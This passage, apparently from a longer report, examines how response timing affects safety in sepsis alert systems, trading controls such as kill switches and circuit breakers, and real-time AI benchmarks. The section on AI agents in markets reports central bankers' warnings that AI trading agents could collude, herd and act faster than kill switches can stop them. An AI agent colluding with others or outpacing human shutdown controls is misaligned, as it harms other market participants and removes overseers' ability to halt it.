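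In Oregon, the apparent warning time shrinks by about two-thirds when it is measured only up to the clinicians' first order. A quarter of the alerts there came more than 81 hours before onset, early enough to doubt that they concerned the same illness.

These figures are also hard to interpret because the alerts were live at all four sites, so some clinicians probably ordered tests because of them. In those cases the "lead time" is the time staff took to respond, and a hospital with slower staff would appear to have an earlier alert. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the scores hidden.

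### A scoring rule that rewards early warnings

PhysioNet, an archive of medical research data, ran a competition in 2019 to predict sepsis in intensive care. Programs had to decide every hour whether to warn about each patient. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* explains that the data marked a septic patient as positive from six hours before onset. The organisers' scoring program gave each hourly decision points that depended on its timing, rather than simply counting correct answers.

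Let h be the hour relative to onset, so that h = −6 means six hours before. For a patient who develops sepsis, the rule is:

- A warning earns (h + 12)/6 points from 12 to 6 hours before onset, rising from 0 to 1. It then earns (3 − h)/9 points, falling back to 0 three hours after onset.
- No warning costs nothing until 6 hours before onset. After that it costs 2(h + 6)/9 points, rising to 2 points three hours after onset.
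- A warning more than 12 hours before onset costs 0.05 points, as does any hour of warning about a patient who never develops sepsis.

Suppose a program starts warning about a septic patient and keeps doing so each hour. Adding up the hours from 12 before onset to 3 after gives these totals:

| Warning starts | Total points |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before onset | 7.5 |
| 6 hours before | 5.0 |
| 3 hours before | 1.7 |
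| At onset | −2.7 |
| 3 hours after | −8.0 |
| Never | −10.0 |

An ordinary accuracy test might count the first four rows as equally correct. Here, a program that starts warning at onset scores 7.7 points lower than one that starts six hours before. The penalty for a false warning is so small that a program could wrongly flag six healthy patients for a whole day each and still score higher if that let it start warning those six hours earlier.

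That exchange rate is a value judgment, and a ward with few nurses might choose a different one. The rule also measures time from an onset that researchers reconstructed from the records, so a program can earn points for a warning that comes after a doctor has already acted. It uses the time when the program produces the warning, whether or not anyone reads it. The evaluation section below covers how to score late answers in other fields.

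### Do earlier alerts just mean more false ones?

Hospital staff have good reason to be wary of early alerts. The earlier a model has to decide, the less it has to go on, and one way to catch patients sooner is to lower the threshold. Valik and colleagues' results show the price:

| Sensitivity | False alarms per true alarm | Median time before onset | Median time before antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
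| 20% | 2.5 | 1 hour | 2.2 hours |
| 42% | 4.1 | 1 hour | 3.2 hours |
| 85% | 9.9 | 2 hours | 5.5 hours |

Staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore all alerts, which is known as alert fatigue, and an alert they don't read gives them no lead time.

The usual way of testing a model can hide this burden. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested Epic's second version on 31,951 stays at Boston-area hospitals, without adapting it to local patients. Judged by one score per stay, as most studies do, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and raised six false alerts for each true one. When they checked the scores every hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the false alerts rose to 24 for each true one. The hourly method is harsh because it counts a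 patient many times if their score stays high all day, but it is closer to what a nurse would experience if the alert kept returning.

Hospitals often respond by silencing repeat alerts. At Duke University's hospitals, a similar alert for patients who are getting worse is silenced for six hours after each notification, according to the university's health innovation institute, DIHI. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but not the proportion that were false. Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence lowered the AUROC to 0.53, little better than guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alert earlier, and the silence then covered the hours when a true alert was due. A hospital could instead allow a new alert during the silence if the score rose sharply, but it would have to test whether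 that brought the false alarms back.

The objection holds for any single model with an adjustable threshold. It is a weaker argument against early alerts in general, because late alerts tire staff too. In Houston, half of the alerts for septic patients came after onset, and many more must have concerned patients whose doctors were already treating them. A hospital that wants fewer interruptions could start by switching off alerts for patients who already have antibiotics and cultures on order, and it would lose little warning time.

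Better models also help. At the threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged by the second version of Epic's model had sepsis, depending on the site, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the first version.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what staff do in response. As with braking in the previous section, a mild response is worthwhile at a much lower probability than a drastic one. If 13 per cent of alerts are correct, there are about seven false ones for each true one. Sending a nurse to check is then justified if missing the chance to help a patient does more than seven times as much harm as a needless visit, which is plausible for sepsis. Starting strong antibiotics in everyone flagged is much harder to justify. Needless visits also do more harm as they add up over a shift, because they take nurses away from other patients who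 may be getting worse.

### From the alert to the bedside

An alert doesn't treat anyone. Somebody has to see it, examine the patient and order treatment, and a pharmacist and a nurse have to prepare and give the drugs. All of this comes out of the lead time. If an alert appears L hours before clinicians would have recognised sepsis on their own, and they take d hours to respond to it with an order, then

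time gained = L − d

At Emory, the median alert came 1.4 hours before the clinicians' first order. If the patient's doctor is busy for an hour and then needs half an hour to examine the patient, the delay d is 1.5 hours and the alert saves no time. With Michigan's 7.1 hours, the same delay would leave more than five hours.

Software design can add to the delay. In Houston, the alert appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart, so a score that passed the threshold at 02:00 could go unseen until someone next opened it. Clinicians are not always reading the charts of the sickest patients. Latency, as defined here, should include this wait, because nobody can act on an alert they haven't seen.

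SCREEN, a large trial on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia from 2019 to 2021, tested sepsis alerts that used a simple rule instead of a trained model. An alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Under the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, alerts went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and the bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge them.

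Even so, doctors acknowledged alerts for only 72 per cent of the patients who had them, according to a summary of the trial by Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises medical research. Within 12 hours of an alert, 14 per cent of patients had a lactate test, compared with 10 per cent on wards where the same alert ran silently. The share given intravenous fluids in that time rose from 7 to 14 per cent. Most flagged patients had neither within 12 hours, though some won't have needed them, since the three signs have causes other than sepsis.

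Some hospitals send the alert directly to people whose job is to respond. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses another Epic model that scores patients' risk of any kind of deterioration every 15 minutes and automatically notifies a rapid response team when a patient reaches the highest risk level. After the group introduced it, the teams' visits to high-risk patients rose from 25.3 to 37.5 per cent of stays, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* (2026).

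How quickly clinicians respond to an alert may matter as much as how quickly the software issues it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, includes a study of TREWS, an alert system that monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals. Among 6,877 septic patients whom it flagged before they received antibiotics, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die than those who waited longer. The comparison was not randomised. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were, but clinicians may also respond faster when a case is clear or the ward is quiet. Whether clinicians have time to check the reasoning behind an alert also affects how US regulators treat the software (see legal requirements below).

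### Do earlier alerts save lives?

Few studies of sepsis models answer this question. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of its 11 studies measured what happened to patients after a hospital began using the alerts.

SCREEN is the largest trial, with 60,055 patients. All the wards began with silent alerts, and about every two months another randomly chosen group of wards switched to visible alerts. After statistical adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 per cent lower with visible alerts. The unadjusted death rates were almost the same, at 3.2 per cent with visible alerts and 3.1 per cent with silent ones.

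The adjustment was reasonable because the trial's design meant that most patients with visible alerts came later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 12 per cent of them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5 per cent of the others. But the finding of a benefit depends on the statistical model having correctly removed the pandemic's effects. The trial also found possible harms. After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts had higher odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest, of starting dialysis, and of an intestinal infection that antibiotics can trigger. Because the alert responded to signs that patients already had, SCREEN tested prompt notice of deterioration more than prediction.

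Two smaller trials in the 2026 review measured treatment times in emergency departments. In one, at a US hospital, 598 septic patients received either standard care or an early warning combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The combination cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Over 28 days, patients in that group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. The message to the pharmacist probably contributed, since it shortened a step that an alert to doctors doesn't affect.

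In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of septic patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60 to 68 per cent. The median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, because the staff were already fast and the alert had little delay to remove.

Less controlled studies have found more favourable results. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 analysis, combined 18 studies and found a 19 per cent lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts. At RWJBarnabas, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 per cent, according to Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*. The researchers credited staff training and response teams as well as the software, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps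 Detect Patients*.

A Korean study from 2026 casts some doubt on the idea that alerts save lives by speeding up treatment. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* covered 8,336 sepsis admissions at hospitals that introduced an AI alert at different times. With the alert, 6.7 per cent of septic patients died in hospital, compared with 9.8 per cent without it, and the difference remained after adjustment. Yet among admissions with alerts, doctors stepped up antibiotics only 2.6 hours sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff may have watched flagged patients more closely in ways that the treatment times don't show, or care may have improved for other reasons while the hospitals were introducing the system.

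These studies compare having an alert with not having one, so they can't show how much an extra hour of lead time helps. A hospital could find out by randomly assigning wards to a threshold that triggers alerts earlier or later for the same model, with the same team responding to both. It would need to record when staff saw each alert as well as when the software raised it.

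## When is a late trading decision or risk check a safety matter?

A late trading decision is a safety matter when the delay can harm people other than the trader. If a program sends an order too late, its owner gets a worse price or misses the trade. If a risk check or a command to stop comes too late, a faulty program keeps trading, and it can move prices for everyone in the market.

### What a late order costs

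When orders have the same price, exchanges usually fill the earliest first, so the first trader to act on a bargain gets it. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models cope with this in HFTBench, a simulated market that replays second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from 5 August 2024. Each model starts with $10,000. When the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices exceeds 2 per cent, every model receives the same information and decides whether to trade. The simulation ranks the models by response time and gives the faster ones better prices.

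The models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had up to 14 billion parameters. Developers can speed up a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, but this also makes it less accurate. Kang and colleagues' method, FPX, keeps most of a model's layers at 8 bits and cuts only the least sensitive ones to 4.

| Model | Precision | Response time | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 16 bits | 1,302 ms | 17.2% |
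| 14 billion | 8 bits | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 14 billion | A fifth of layers at 4 bits, the rest at 8 | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| 14 billion | Two-fifths at 4 bits | 623 ms | 12.9% |
| 14 billion | Three-fifths at 4 bits | 558 ms | 0% |
| 7 billion | 16 bits | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 bits | 394 ms | −12.9% |
| 7 billion | A tenth of layers at 4 bits, the rest at 8 | 386 ms | −7.3% |

Speed helped only as long as the decisions stayed good. The large model earned more as compression cut its response time to 0.7 seconds, but further compression ruined its output. At about 0.62 seconds, the compressed large model made money while the uncompressed small one lost it. Running the small model faster increased its losses because its trades were bad.

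Kang and colleagues also had models play the video game Street Fighter. A model with 3 billion parameters did best, answering in 195 milliseconds. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so answering faster than that didn't help. The best model size therefore depended on the task as well as the speed.

The trading returns are weak evidence of real profits. They come from two shares on one day, when prices were falling sharply around the world, and from an invented rule for how much each delay costs. Real high-frequency traders also measure their delays in microseconds.

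The small model would have done better by not trading. Doing nothing is a safe fallback for most late orders. The main exception is an order meant to reduce risk, such as selling shares bought with borrowed money as their price falls. If that order is late, the lender may lose money too.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody had ordered. The program was ordinary software, not AI, but this is one of the best-documented cases of a program being stopped too late. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

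Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Shortly before 1 August, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders activated the old code. It had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so now it kept sending orders indefinitely.

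In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

The orders themselves were wrong, which is a content failure. The timing failure was in stopping them, because Knight had correct information early enough to act:

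- From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails about an error in the router, all before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- One part of Knight's software recognised that the customers' orders were already complete, but it did not pass this on to the router.
- When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected that limit to the router. The monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were out of date.

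Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, and an automatic block could have stopped the orders then. The positions grew by about $740 million on average for every five minutes people spent looking for the cause.

Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too. Disconnecting the router first would have stopped the positions from growing while they looked for the fault.

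Knight's trades gave some other traders worse prices than they would have got otherwise, and gave some better ones. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

Knight had also received a warning the previous October, when a trading desk kept using test data from a weekend exercise after the market opened on Monday. The desk's stale quotes cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not look more broadly at whether its controls could stop erroneous orders.

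### Checks before an order and alerts after it

Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The rule was less than two years old at the time of the failure. Before it, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks, which could save time.

In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC explained why checks after the trade were not enough. Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

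The rule requires brokers to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it appears to be a duplicate. The check must come before the order reaches the market, but the rule doesn't set a time limit in seconds. A slow check therefore mainly harms the trader, who may lose money while the order waits. If the check came afterwards, a delay would let faulty orders keep reaching the market, where they could harm others.

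The check also has to come after the last step that could go wrong. Knight had controls on orders entering the router, but the fault was in the router, and Knight did not compare the orders leaving it with those that had entered. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets time limits for trading firms. The UK kept it in its own law after leaving the EU.

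| What a firm must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Check an order's price, value and volume | Before the order enters the market |
| Alert staff to unexpected trading by an algorithm | Within five seconds of the event |
| Act on the alert | "As soon as possible" |
| Cancel any or all unexecuted orders (the "kill functionality") | "Immediately", when the firm decides to |
| Raise alerts about possible market manipulation | By the start of the next trading day, or the end of it if the process is manual |

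The five-second limit applies only to the alert. In the SEC's example, the program would send 5,000 orders worth $30 million in those five seconds and continue until somebody acted. The kill function cancels orders that are still waiting but cannot undo completed trades, and at Knight, millions of trades were already complete.

RTS 6 therefore also requires the trading system to switch itself off after a preset number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. An automatic stop suits a fast system better than an alert because a slow human decision delays the restart rather than the stop.

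National supervisors have applied these rules differently. In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a non-binding briefing to make supervision more consistent. It covers checks before trades and touches on AI. According to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*, the briefing followed a review prompted by a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022.

### How a pause gives people time

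A firm's own checks can stop its faulty orders, but prices can also collapse when many firms sell at once for reasons that make sense to each of them. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in minutes and recovered soon afterwards.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade publication's summary of the official investigation, describes a crash centred on the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 contracts. Investors with a lasting reason to sell, including that fund, sold about 80,000, while those with a lasting reason to buy took only about 50,000. By 2:45:28, waiting orders to buy shares in SPY, a fund that follows the same index, had fallen to a quarter of their morning level. At that moment, the exchange, CME,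 automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to rise, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

When prices are falling fast, a decision to buy can be out of date before the order arrives. A buyer who thinks a contract is cheap at one price may find it trading far lower a second later. She can't tell whether it is a bargain or the seller knows something she doesn't, so the cautious response is to withdraw her order. If many buyers do the same, the price falls further and drives out more of them, much as a delayed correction can make a machine swing more widely.

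A pause interrupts this loop by holding the last price still while traders check their data, compare the price with those of similar investments, and enter or cancel orders. CME Group (2010) said this happened and led to the recovery. CME was praising its own safeguard, and we can't tell from one event what prices would have done without the pause. But the timing is consistent with CME's explanation, and the recovery did not depend on the original seller stopping.

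The five-second pause gives someone deciding whether to buy more time, but still very little. A trader who is already watching the screen can cancel an order in five seconds, but she can hardly find out why prices are falling. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee concluded the pause had worked well but could be too short after major news. The pause also covered only one market, and a second shortage of buyers, this time in individual shares, began at about 2:45.

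Longer pauses have a drawback, because people who urgently need to sell can't, and may rush to sell something else that is still trading.

### AI agents in the market

Regulators have become more concerned about AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with little human direction. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, he warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make it harder to find buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

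These are mainly warnings about what could happen. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, said in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. By that autumn, agents were beginning to take on more discretion in trading strategies, European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde said in a speech reported in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

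Many agents could react to the same news in the same way at once. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this concern about traders who rely on a few models trained on similar data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He also warned that agents could move customers' deposits out of a bank faster than the bank could respond. A bank that needs a day to raise cash might survive a week-long run but not an hour-long one.

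Checks inside each firm may miss this danger, because every order can be within its firm's limits. Breeden therefore raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI. The Bank is also running simulations with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which agent features cause herding.

Such switches might not work in time. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that experts from banking, technology and academia thought agents might shorten decision times so much that kill switches and circuit breakers would struggle to keep up. The language models in HFTBench took 0.4 to 1.3 seconds to answer, which is slow for a trading program but far faster than a manager can decide whether to shut one down.

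Some members of the group also worried that a kill switch could stop payments across the financial system, in which case stopping would not be a safe fallback. Others asked whether AI posed any risk that ordinary automated trading did not. Knight and the flash crash support their doubt, since both happened without AI. But an AI agent may behave differently each time it gets the same inputs, whereas a conventional program usually repeats the same mistake, so safeguards for an agent are harder to test beforehand.

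### Does harm to a market count as a safety harm?

The National Academies' definition of safety covers physical harm to people or property, so it excludes most financial losses. Nobody was injured at Knight, and much of the money it lost went to the traders on the other side. Exchanges can sometimes cancel obviously mistaken trades, and on 6 May 2010 prices recovered within the day. If losing money were enough to count, every slow order in HFTBench would be a safety failure, and the term would be too broad to be of much use.

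But a recovery in prices doesn't repay an investor who sold at the bottom, and other traders had no say in how Knight tested its software. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 partly to protect other market participants and the stability of the financial system. Knight's failure also fits Avizienis and colleagues' definition of a catastrophic failure, since the firm lost $460 million while handling 212 small orders. The OECD's AI incident monitor also takes a broad view of harm. Its entry *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), which is not an official OECD position, lists Breeden's warning because a market meltdown could be a significant harm.

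The case for including market harm is strongest when the losses fall on outsiders and are hard to reverse. A trading firm's own losses don't meet that standard, however large. Knight's effect on other traders comes closer, although some of them gained and the SEC did not say how much the others lost. On the four-question test, Knight's late stop was a safety failure only if financial harm to outsiders counts.

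A failure that spread to banks or payments would much more clearly be a safety matter. If a late stop command left people without their wages for a week, some would be unable to buy food or medicine, and the harm would be physical even by the narrow definition. Engineers who build trading systems therefore have reason to treat a stop command as having a hard deadline, even though most late stops will cost only money.

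## What do current tests show when the clock keeps running?

AI models do much worse when their environment keeps changing while they think than when it pauses. In a test from late 2026, two models that completed 70 per cent of tasks with the clock stopped completed only 14 and 24 per cent with it running. The best of the 12 models tested reached 44 per cent. Slowness explains only some of these failures, because models also fail many of the same tasks when they have unlimited time.

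Most benchmarks pause until the model answers. In a game, the falling piece stops in mid-air, and on a simulated website the last ticket stays on sale. A model that takes a minute gets the same score as one that takes a second. HFTBench, the trading simulation, keeps running while the model works, and researchers have built other benchmarks that do the same with driving video, phone apps and games.

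### Comparing a detector's answer with the present

In an early example from research on self-driving cars, *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) tested object-detection software by comparing the true positions of objects at each video frame with the latest output the software had finished by then. The paper calls this measure streaming accuracy. An ordinary test compares the software's output for a frame with the true positions in that same frame.

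If a detector needs 0.7 seconds per image, its output is 0.7 seconds old when it appears and 1.4 seconds old when the next output replaces it. A car crossing the scene at 50 km/h will have moved about 10 metres by the first point and 19 metres by the second, so a box that was accurate for the image no longer contains the car.

On city driving video at 30 frames a second, the most accurate detector scored 38.0 out of 100 in the ordinary test and 6.2 in the streaming test.

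| Detector | Time per image | Streaming accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast enough for every frame | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| In between | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| In between, with better timing | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| Slower, with better timing and movement prediction | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The fastest detector kept up with the camera but made too many mistakes. The best detector without additions was too slow to process every frame, which contradicts the common rule that software must match the camera's speed.

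The better timing came from sometimes waiting for a new frame instead of starting on the last one at once. If the detector finishes 30 milliseconds after the last frame arrived, waiting 3 milliseconds for the next one gives a fresher answer. Predicting where each object would be by the time the output was ready helped more, and made a slower, more accurate detector worthwhile. Even with unlimited processors in simulation, the score reached only 20.3, because extra processors let the software work on more frames at once but don't make any single frame quicker to process. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the method to software that locates objects in three dimensions.

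### A phone that doesn't wait

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as assistants on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including e-mail, a calendar and a taxi service. One group of tasks, the time split, depends on acting at the right moment. In one example, the assistant has to message the user's colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes.

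The phone's clock advances while the model generates its answer, so messages can arrive and deadlines can pass. To handle server outages and rate limits, the software pauses the simulation during each answer and then moves the clock forward to account for the generation time. A checking program compares every action that changes something on the phone with a reference solution and allows only a limited timing error.

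OpenAI's GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, had the best overall score but completed none of the time tasks. When Froger and colleagues made generation take no simulated time, GPT-5 completed 34.4 per cent of them, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1 to 26.7 per cent. Claude therefore did better than GPT-5 on these tasks only when generation took up simulated time.

GPT-5 did better on ordinary tasks but worse on timed ones when it reasoned more. As its reasoning effort increased from minimal to low to high, its score for carrying out long sequences of actions rose from 31.9 to 52.7 to 69.2 per cent, while its score on the timed tasks fell from 5.2 to 2.3 per cent to zero.

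Even with the delay removed, GPT-5 failed about two in three time tasks. Some of these tasks require several actions at nearly the same time, but the software connecting the models to the phone allowed only one at a time. The failures therefore reflect limits in the test's design as well as in the models.

These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But Meta's official *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still had no entries later than September 2025 when it was archived in June 2026. Its highest time score was 8.5 per cent, from a version of Claude 4 Sonnet that reasons before acting.

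### Using tokens as a clock

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a test made up of three games. In Freeway, the model crosses several lanes of traffic. In Snake, it steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears. In Overcooked, it makes soup with a scripted partner. Each game moves on at fixed intervals, and if the model has not chosen an action by then, the game applies a default one. In Overcooked, the default is to stand still, which only wastes time. In Freeway and Snake, the default is to keep moving in the same direction, which in Snake eventually means hitting a wall.

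The game advances one step for every 32,000 tokens the model generates at the lowest time pressure, and one for every 4,000 at the highest. Measuring time in tokens instead of seconds makes the test repeatable, because a busy server can't change the result.

Wen and colleagues compared two kinds of agent, using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The reactive agent answers at every step without long reasoning. The planning agent reasons for as long as it needs before producing a series of moves, and the game may change in the meantime. The table gives average scores across the three games, on a scale from 0 to 1. The time-pressure columns are for games of medium difficulty, and the difficulty columns are for games that allow 8,000 tokens per step.

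| Agent | Lowest time pressure | Highest time pressure | Easy games | Hard games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Reactive | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| AgileThinker | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

AgileThinker, the paper's own design, runs both kinds of reasoning in parallel. One model plans continuously. Near the end of each step, a second model looks at the current game state, reads whatever the planner has written so far, and chooses one action. It doesn't have to wait for the planner to finish, which is the main difference from earlier systems that pair a fast model with a slow one.

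One game of Snake shows why unfinished reasoning can be useful. The reactive agent on its own moved toward the nearest food, trapped itself and crashed three steps later. The planner was still working from an old board, but its unfinished reasoning had already identified the food as a trap. In AgileThinker, the fast model could use that warning while choosing moves based on the current board.

The combined system, AgileThinker, did not always score highest. In Snake at the highest time pressure, the reactive agent scored 0.48 and AgileThinker 0.42, perhaps because the planner had too little time to produce useful advice. At the lowest pressure, the planning agent scored 0.96 and AgileThinker 0.83. AgileThinker also has the advantage of running two models at once. But when the two had to share limited computing capacity, its average score at 8,000 tokens per step fell only from 0.77 to 0.72,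 so extra computing power is not the main reason it works.

The simpler remedy of making the planning model think less worked poorly. When Wen and colleagues cut off its reasoning at 4,000 tokens and required an action, it scored 0.01, because it usually had no useful move ready. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lets users limit its reasoning, but it often exceeded the limit.

Token count is a reasonable stand-in for time on one steady server. On DeepSeek's own service, each token took about 0.047 seconds, and running time rose almost linearly with the number of tokens. In a check with a real clock, AgileThinker had an average score of 0.74, compared with 0.39 for the reactive agent and 0.05 for the planning agent.

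But each step in that check lasted six minutes. Even the highest time pressure in the main test, 4,000 tokens, corresponds to more than three minutes per move, far longer than a driver has.

A token clock also leaves out network and queue delays, and it counts every token as the same amount of time. In the laboratory-decision experiments described earlier, a busy server took twice as long to produce each token. Models divide text into tokens differently, so Wen and colleagues warn against using their test to rank models from different developers.

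### Newer models and three clocks

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, ran newer models on 50 tasks, 30 on simulated websites and 20 in games. The tasks include winning an auction and steering a snake to five apples. The model receives a new screenshot at most once a second. Six of the models did the tasks under three clocks. The paused clock stops during each answer, the token clock charges one second for every 64 tokens, and the wall clock runs in real time. These are the success rates at low reasoning effort:

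| Model | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 24% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 34% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16% | 22% | 16% |

With only 50 tasks, differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance, but larger ones help show why a model's score falls. Kimi K3 lost most of its score under the token clock, which suggests that it wrote too much before acting. Its score rose from 24 to 58 per cent when Tang and colleagues counted one second for every 128 tokens instead of every 64. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost little under the token clock and much more in real time, so faster delivery would help it more than shorter answers.

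The last two models in the table are designed for fast conversation. GPT-Realtime-2 took only 1.6 seconds per decision, but it failed most tasks even with the clock paused, so making it faster would not have helped much.

GPT-6 Astra had the best real-time result, completing 42 to 44 per cent of tasks in each of three runs at high effort. It took about 4 seconds per decision, longer than several models that did far worse. Tang and colleagues did not run it with the clock paused, so their results don't show how much the delay lowered its score.

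Higher reasoning effort improved all six models' results when the clock was paused. In real time, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the first run from 16 to 8 per cent. Under the token clock, it lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44 to 30 per cent but raised Kimi K3's from 24 to 36 per cent. Whether more reasoning helps in limited time depends on the model and the task, so developers can't assume the fastest setting is always best.

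*Beyond Scaling* (2026), which pits language models against each other in games, also found that reasoning models did worse in real time. One of the two leaders was a version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning, while the reasoning version of the same model dropped sharply. The other leader, GLM-4.6, did well partly because it ran on fast servers.

### What goes wrong besides slowness

Tang and colleagues had an AI model sort 2,326 failures from the real-time runs by their main cause. It attributed 19 per cent to thinking for too long, 13 per cent to acting or waiting at the wrong moment, and 9 per cent to missing a change. Most of the rest were unfinished attempts, some of them caused by slow servers, and ordinary mistakes such as clicking in the wrong place.

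In a board game with a 10-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit and then spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates. In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road ahead, chose to wait for a second, and crashed. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly closed bookings for a cancelled cruise but did not notice when an update reopened them. Only the first failure came from taking too long to answer, so a faster model could still fail in the other two ways.

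In *GPTNT*, Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture in a cooperative bomb-defusal game. One player sees the bomb, the other has the manual, and they have to exchange messages before a countdown ends. Five models, each playing with a copy of itself, attempted ten bombs with several puzzles each. None of the models defused any bombs in real time, although nine of ten human pairs defused at least one.

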